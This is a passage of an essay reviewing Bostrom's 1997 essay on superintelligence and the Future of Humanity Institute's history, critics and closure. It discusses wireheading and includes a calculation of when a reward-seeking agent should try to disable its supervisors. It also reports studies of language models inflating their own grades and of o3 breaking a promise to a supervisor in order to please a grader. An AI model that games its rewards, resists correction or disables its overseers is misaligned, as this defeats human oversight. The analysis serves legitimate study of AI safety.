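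At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they infer that AI progress at Anthropic has been about 1.7 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily judge how METR reached its estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

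Bostrom's forecast, with 11 or 12 years left, looks much more plausible than it did when he wrote his cautious postscript in 2008.

Superintelligence is also one of the six items in the Technology Postulate, several of which should be feasible by about 2067. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could soon tell us how to build things atom by atom, which would make almost everything else possible. If so, several of the six would probably arrive close together, so the 70-year test is largely a second test of his superintelligence forecast, with 30 more years allowed.

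### Would a superintelligence work for pleasure?

The essay lists more than twenty questions for a "philosophy of superintelligence". Some became central problems in AI safety, partly through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They include whether people could program such a machine to be good or whether fixed rules would fit badly with flexible thinking, whether it could trick humans into serving its aims despite strict precautions, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. Other questions, such as whether superintelligences would be interested in art and religion, have had little influence.

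The essay explores only one topic further, the motivation of such a machine. Bostrom imagines a system that understands its own workings and can change them as it likes, which he calls "autopotent". He thinks superintelligences will tend to be autopotent, either because we let them or because they are cunning enough to manage it anyway. In his example, the system's makers offer it pleasure if it solves a hard physics problem.

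If it ultimately wants pleasure, it will notice that it can give up physics and turn the pleasure on directly, as intensely as possible and for as long as it likes. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

Now suppose that the system ultimately wants the physics problem solved. It could still give itself pleasure, or even a false belief that it had found the solution, but it would have no reason to, because it would know that neither would solve the problem. Bostrom concludes that no stable autopotent system could be an egoistic hedonist, but one with goals in the outside world could work. Pleasure might still play a part if the system also considered it bad to change its own motives.

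Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the argument against pleasure. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and that an agent values a reward γ times as much for each step it has to wait, where γ is less than 1. Tampering always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. Tampering for ever is then worth

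1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no plan can do better. One step of honest work costs the agent at least 1 − r, which it can never recover, so it should always tamper.

The proof assumes that the agent can tamper at every step, whatever it has done before. Bostrom makes a similar assumption in passing, when he supposes that the system is convinced its supervisors won't interfere. If the supervisors instead permanently switched off any system after one step of tampering, honest work could be better for the system. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, tampering would be worth 1, while honest work forever would be worth up to 50. But tampering without interference would be worth 100. If the system could try to disable its supervisors, and would be switched off if it failed, it should try once its chance of success exceeded about one half.

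Bostrom is too quick to say that a pleasure-seeking system would not care about any other problem. Even after wireheading itself, it would need electricity, working hardware, and people not to unplug it. If it wanted its pleasure to last, it would have a reason to secure all of these.

His alternative also has a gap, because he doesn't explain how to give a machine a goal in the outside world. Developers today mostly score a model's outputs and adjust the model to score better. A model whose goal is to do the task will behave the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the scores are accurate. A model might also have neither goal, only habits that scored well. If developers give a system the wrong goal, a value against changing its motives could make things worse by giving it a reason to resist correction.

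### Reward-seeking in trained models

Africa and Ting also tested whether language models would learn to wirehead. They trained two small models to summarize news articles, classify film reviews and do simple arithmetic. In some runs the reward came from an outside measure of quality, and in others from the model's own grade of its answer. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score stayed at about 0.05. With an outside reward, it scored about 0.20.

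These models sometimes gave themselves high grades, and training strengthened that behavior, whereas Bostrom's system studies itself and discovers a shortcut. Wireheading also didn't always replace the task, since the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something subtler in OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model. They took versions saved early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

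Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding job where breaking the promise was the way to succeed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, as a share of cases.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. When the documents described conflicts between these other authorities, the models' behaviour changed much less.

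This is good evidence that training can fail to instil the goal developers intend, which is the step missing from Bostrom's argument. It isn't evidence of wireheading, because the late version earned its expected reward by finishing the job and didn't try to rewire itself. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake, as Bostrom's hedonist would, from one that wants it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

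### From desires to predictions

Bostrom thinks that an agent's motives become more useful for prediction as its power grows. A powerless person's desires have little effect on the world, but a civilization with very advanced technology can get most of what it wants. Desires can change, but drugs and brain implants may let people choose them. For example, a smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes has a higher-order desire, a desire about what to desire, and a good enough drug would remove the craving.

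Bostrom therefore suggests that a long-range forecaster might mainly need to know the limits of physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when such technology arrives. In his message to the Extropians of 22 July 1997, he identifies these people more precisely as the influential members of the society that develops the first superintelligence. One can argue that their higher-order desires will determine what happens in a growing sphere around the Earth.

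Bostrom had posted the essay's fullest treatment of this idea to the same list as *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom 1997) on 1 February 1997, more than two months before the essay went online. The wording changed little afterwards, so this part is easier to date than most of the essay.

Bostrom begins with the convergence hypothesis, according to which civilizations develop towards the same final state wherever they start. This might explain why none of them has colonized the galaxy. He points out that if our civilization would meet the same fate whatever we turned it into, we would be powerless to change the world in the long run.

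Bostrom argues for a weaker claim, the track hypothesis. On this view, civilizations roughly like ours can follow only one or a few long-run courses, and a civilization that has started along one is unlikely to leave it without major outside interference. He illustrates this with a story he calls "somewhat ludicrous". Every civilization like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with about equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they come to dominate their culture, and they use drugs and electrodes to keep believers and win converts. After taking over the Earth, they start turning the universe into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god.

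A forecaster in that world couldn't tell whether A or B would win but could rule out almost every other outcome. A small effort might decide the fate of the universe if it came before either religion was established, but even an enormous one might achieve nothing afterwards.

For the real world, Bostrom suggests several basic values that might define the tracks:

- the greatest total pleasure
- the average of what people now want to want
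- consciousness and deep or religious experience
- the greatest possible reproduction
- practical power, such as safety and computing capacity
- annihilation, which he includes partly because it could happen without anyone wanting it

### Gaps in the track argument

Bostrom says that these are only fragments of an argument and that a full version would probably need a book. The largest gap is the assumption that influential agents have only a few basic desires. He supports this assumption by suggesting that many desires are really desires for something else. In his example, people play golf for fun, so they would presumably give it up if direct brain stimulation were harmless and much more fun. But some golfers want to play well on a real course, and a pleasant feeling wouldn't give them that. Bostrom's own argument about the physics problem depends on this distinction between wanting to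 achieve something and wanting the feeling it brings.

Even a few basic desires might produce many tracks. If one group wants pleasure and another wants religious experience, they may fight until one wins, or they may divide the universe between them. The split could be in any proportion, so the possible outcomes would form a continuous range.

Competition raises another problem. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, which double in a year if fully reinvested. One group spends half of each year's growth on what it enjoys, so it grows by 50% a year, while its rival reinvests everything and grows by 100%. After 20 years, the rival is more than 300 times as large. If groups compete in this way, what fills the universe depends on which one grows fastest, whatever the others would have preferred.

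Bostrom recognizes this possibility when he asks whether competition between value systems might favour maximal reproduction. The possibility doesn't refute the track hypothesis, since a universe full of the fastest growers would itself be a track. But it undermines his reason for believing the hypothesis, which was that powerful agents get what they want. In his July message, he avoids the problem by assuming, without argument, that the first society to develop superintelligence has no serious rivals.

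The message also depends on the assumption that the influential people in that society can pass their desires on to the machines they build. The results of Højmark and colleagues make this doubtful. If a superintelligence acquired goals in training that nobody had chosen, a forecaster might learn very little from knowing its makers' higher-order desires.

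## From the essay to a research institute and its critics

Bostrom returned to most of the essay's topics over the next two decades. Some passages look like first drafts of his best-known work, but he might have written the later papers even without the essay, because many of the ideas came from people he went on talking to for years.

### Simulated worlds

In the essay, Bostrom asks whether our whole universe might be a simulation on a computer in another one. He says he doesn't "know of any good reason" why anyone would build it, but suggests that the builders might be curious, or might think that a universe like ours is worth having for its own sake. He borrows the physicist Frank Tipler's idea that people in the far future might bring their parents back to life, and those parents would want their own parents back, and so on until everyone had returned.

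He then tries to learn something about these "hacker-gods" from our world. With unlimited computing power, they might run every possible world. For each world as orderly as ours, there are countless others that are nearly the same but contain some irregularity, such as a table flying into the air in 1958 for no reason. We would then almost certainly live in a disorderly world. We don't, so perhaps regular worlds take less computing power to run and the builders have a limited supply.

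The argument that made the subject famous, published in 2003, doesn't need a motive. Bostrom, in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three statements is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history.
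3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let f be the share of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, and N the average number of these simulations that a posthuman civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the share of people like us who are simulated is

fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in 100 becomes posthuman, that one in 100 of those is interested in simulating its ancestors, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. That averages 100 simulations per civilization, counting those that run none, so about 99% of people like us are simulated. The share stays low only if almost no civilizations become posthuman or those that do run almost no simulations.

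A million simulations is a reasonable number. By the estimates of the brain's speed that Bostrom used in 1998, simulating the mental lives of 100 billion people who each live 50 years would take between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ operations. He supposed that a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second.

The argument also assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, and that if 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, we should be 99% sure that we are. The second assumption is weaker than the one behind the doomsday argument, because it compares us only with people who can't tell their situation from ours. Bostrom could therefore reject the doomsday argument and keep this one. In 2011 Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki pointed out that the formula needed a repair, because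 it fails if the civilizations that run simulations have had far fewer people in their history than those that don't.

Moravec had already told *Wired* in 1995 that we are probably in a simulation, because there would be many copies of our world and at most one original. Bostrom added the other two possibilities. His 1997 doubt about the builders' motives became a weak reason to accept the second statement, weak because practically every posthuman civilization would have to lack a motive or be kept from acting on it. He had found the same uniformity "extraordinary" when he asked why nobody had colonized the galaxy. Bostrom (2005) returned to the builders' motives in *Why Make a Matrix?*, asking how they could justify a world full of suffering people whom they systematically deceive.

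### Existential risk

The essay mentions several ways humanity might end, such as tiny self-copying machines consuming the biosphere or terrorists using them as weapons. But Bostrom raises these dangers mainly as possible explanations for why we see no signs of alien civilizations, and he has no general term for them.

Bostrom first wrote *Existential Risks* (2002) in 2001. According to his *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, it expanded on a talk he had given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. In the paper, he grouped nuclear war with the dangers of nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He argued that ordinary ways of managing risk don't work for such threats because we usually learn to handle a danger by suffering some accidents and improving our precautions, which is impossible if an accident leaves no survivors.

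Bostrom defined an existential disaster as one that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential for desirable development. A sufficiently horrible world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if nobody died, but a plague that killed 95% of humanity would not if the survivors could rebuild. Human extinction might not count if we had successors who carried on what we valued. Bostrom had made a similar exception for intelligent machines in his note on the doomsday argument.

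In *The Future of Humanity*, circulated as a draft in 2007, Bostrom restated the essay's call. He complained that people use the future for stories and political causes and seldom try to form true beliefs about it. Two writers on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, had argued that society needs resilient institutions rather than accurate predictions. Bostrom answered that people would still have to predict which institutions would be resilient.

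Bostrom sorted possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau near our present level, and a posthuman condition. He distinguished them mainly by technology, whereas in 1997 he had distinguished the long-run courses of civilizations mainly by what powerful agents want. He thought that repeated collapse becomes less likely the further ahead one looks. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, only about one civilization in 200 would still be cycling after 50 rounds. A plateau might last longer, but if physics allows further progress, somebody would have to stop research everywhere and permanently. That leaves extinction and a posthuman condition as the most likely outcomes. In this paper he no longer argued that philosophers are the right people to study these futures.

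### The institute

By then Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift until then. Ough says a small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.3 million up to 2012.

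The essay probably had little to do with the gift. Martin had his own view that this would be a "make or break century", and Bostrom doesn't cite the essay in *The Future of Humanity*. Sandberg does cite it in a footnote, to show that members had been discussing the dangers of AI for many years. The essay is best read as an early plan that Bostrom later got the money to try.

Bostrom had difficulty finding polymaths. Sandberg recalls that many applicants were too narrow and had little interest in linking their research to anyone else's. The institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to only about 30%. In 2018 it began training its own generalists through a two-year programme for young researchers. At its peak it had about 40 staff.

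The institute's method was to pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract other researchers and then move on. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement, which it had mostly dropped by the early 2010s because other subjects seemed more urgent. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme there on the governance of AI. The programme became the institute's largest team, and left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

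One of the institute's clearest results was a limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated it from the fact that our species has lasted about 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been about 10%. The true risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about a tenth of a percent per century, and any much larger risk must come from ourselves.

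An obvious objection is that our survival may tell us little, since we could not have observed our own extinction. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a way around this problem for disasters that destroy whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. They reasoned from our place in time, as the doomsday argument does, but reached a reassuring conclusion.

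### *Superintelligence* and its influence

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). Two of the book's central ideas have precursors in the essay. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In the essay, Bostrom called it "suspicious" to assume that superintelligences would be drawn to spiritual or intellectual pursuits, and warned against applying human psychology to them. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom mentioned safety, influence and computing power as practical aims in the essay, but didn't argue that nearly every machine would pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did much to develop that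 argument before 2014.

The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. The institute's income also rose, and Sandberg lists £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 alone. Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at the institute before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

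It is hard to say whether this influence made the world safer. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Asked about the institute's legacy, Bostrom told Ough it was too early to tell.

There is better evidence that people listened to Bostrom than that they changed their decisions. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, which the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research, covers events up to 2013. It lists advice to a US State Department forum, the arms company BAE Systems and the World Economic Forum, along with lectures, interviews and a BBC article with 1.2 million readers in a day. It also gives two examples of people acting on the work. The insurer Amlin put £900,000 into joint research on systemic risk, and Bostrom's work inspired a centre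 for existential risk at Cambridge. Oxford had a financial interest in making the case look strong, so it would probably have named a law or government policy that had changed if it could, but it named none.

The later record is a little better. Institute staff helped write a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Brauner and colleagues, some of them at the institute, estimated how well different government measures had worked against the virus. Sandberg says their paper became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of *Science*.

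### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Former staff blame the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so that much of the £13.3 million went unspent. One administrator counted the emails it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and there were 308. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

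Insiders also criticize how Bostrom ran the institute. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, who wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, told Bostrom in a letter that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute neglected university politics and failed to reorganize as it grew. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

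In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996 and apologized for it. He had claimed in the email that black people are less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which ended in August with the finding that his apology was sincere.

The university has said little except that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research. Bostrom says it told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email was not a factor.

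Bad management may explain why relations broke down, but the two sides also wanted different things from research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

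This counts against the essay's claim that philosophy was the natural home for such work. Bostrom had relied on philosophers' freedom to study whatever interested them, but a philosophy faculty also has to hire, promote and fill teaching posts, and it judges people by what other philosophers think of their papers. The faculty did house the institute for 19 years, and Oxford claimed the institute's influence as an achievement in philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, had outlasted it in the same faculty when Ough's book came out in 2025. So a philosophy faculty could house some of this research, but it was poorly suited to a growing team of polymaths.

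### Whose idea of a good future?

The most serious criticism of the field concerns its values. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximizing total welfare, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our choices today. They said that few people hold all these views, yet the field's main definitions depend on them. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), a history of the field, S. J. Beard and Émile Torres had also described its first phase as explicitly transhumanist.

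The early documents support much of this. Leiter Reports' *The Philosophy of the Future* quotes the institute's founding question, which begins "which parts of the transhuman vision are worth achieving". The 2002 paper classifies any future in which humans survive but can never become posthuman as an existential disaster. By that definition, if people lived contentedly for a million years with roughly today's technology but could never go further, it would be a disaster of the same broad kind as extinction, though many people would call it a success.

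Priorities also depend on values. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years in colonizing space to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If the future could last a billion years, that delay would take up one percent of it. The calculation gives enormous weight to people who might never exist, and someone who thinks we have no duty to bring them into existence has no reason to accept the argument.

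Defenders reply that people can oppose extinction without being transhumanists or utilitarians. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that our obligations to past generations and to people now alive also give us reasons to prevent it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the present generation. Bostrom's definition also refers to "desirable" development without saying what is desirable, so people with other ideals can use it.

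This reply works well for extinction, and much of the institute's work on pandemics and AI needs no more than that. It works less well for futures in which humanity survives, because somebody then has to decide which developments are desirable. The 2002 paper had already included becoming posthuman among them. Under the essay's own rule about advice, Bostrom should have said that surviving without becoming posthuman is a disaster *if you want* posthumanity. He never hid his transhumanism, but the term came to be used without mention of it. The University of Oxford repeats the definition in its case study without mentioning that people disagree about what counts as desirable.

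Cremer also told Ough that researchers should study the institutions that produce risks, rather than sort risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics. Factory farming, for example, makes pandemics more likely, and its owners keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. Staff at the institute usually answered that such work was valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small group.

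### After Oxford

Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia. He now works through his own Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, given that they will die without better medicine but superintelligence might kill them. He leaves future generations out of the calculation, so the usual complaint about longtermism doesn't apply.

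Ord joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university. It also employs the philosopher William MacAskill. Sandberg went to the Mimir Center in Stockholm. Within four months of closing the institute, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy, with different staff and more emphasis on classical philosophy.

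AI companies now employ philosophers too. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has written about whose values an AI system should follow. Amanda Askell has worked at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude, and Joe Carlsmith, who devised the example of the Earth at the centre of the universe, joined Anthropic in 2025. Philosophers in these jobs can influence how developers train the most advanced systems, which nobody at the institute could do in 2005. But their employers also profit from selling those systems.
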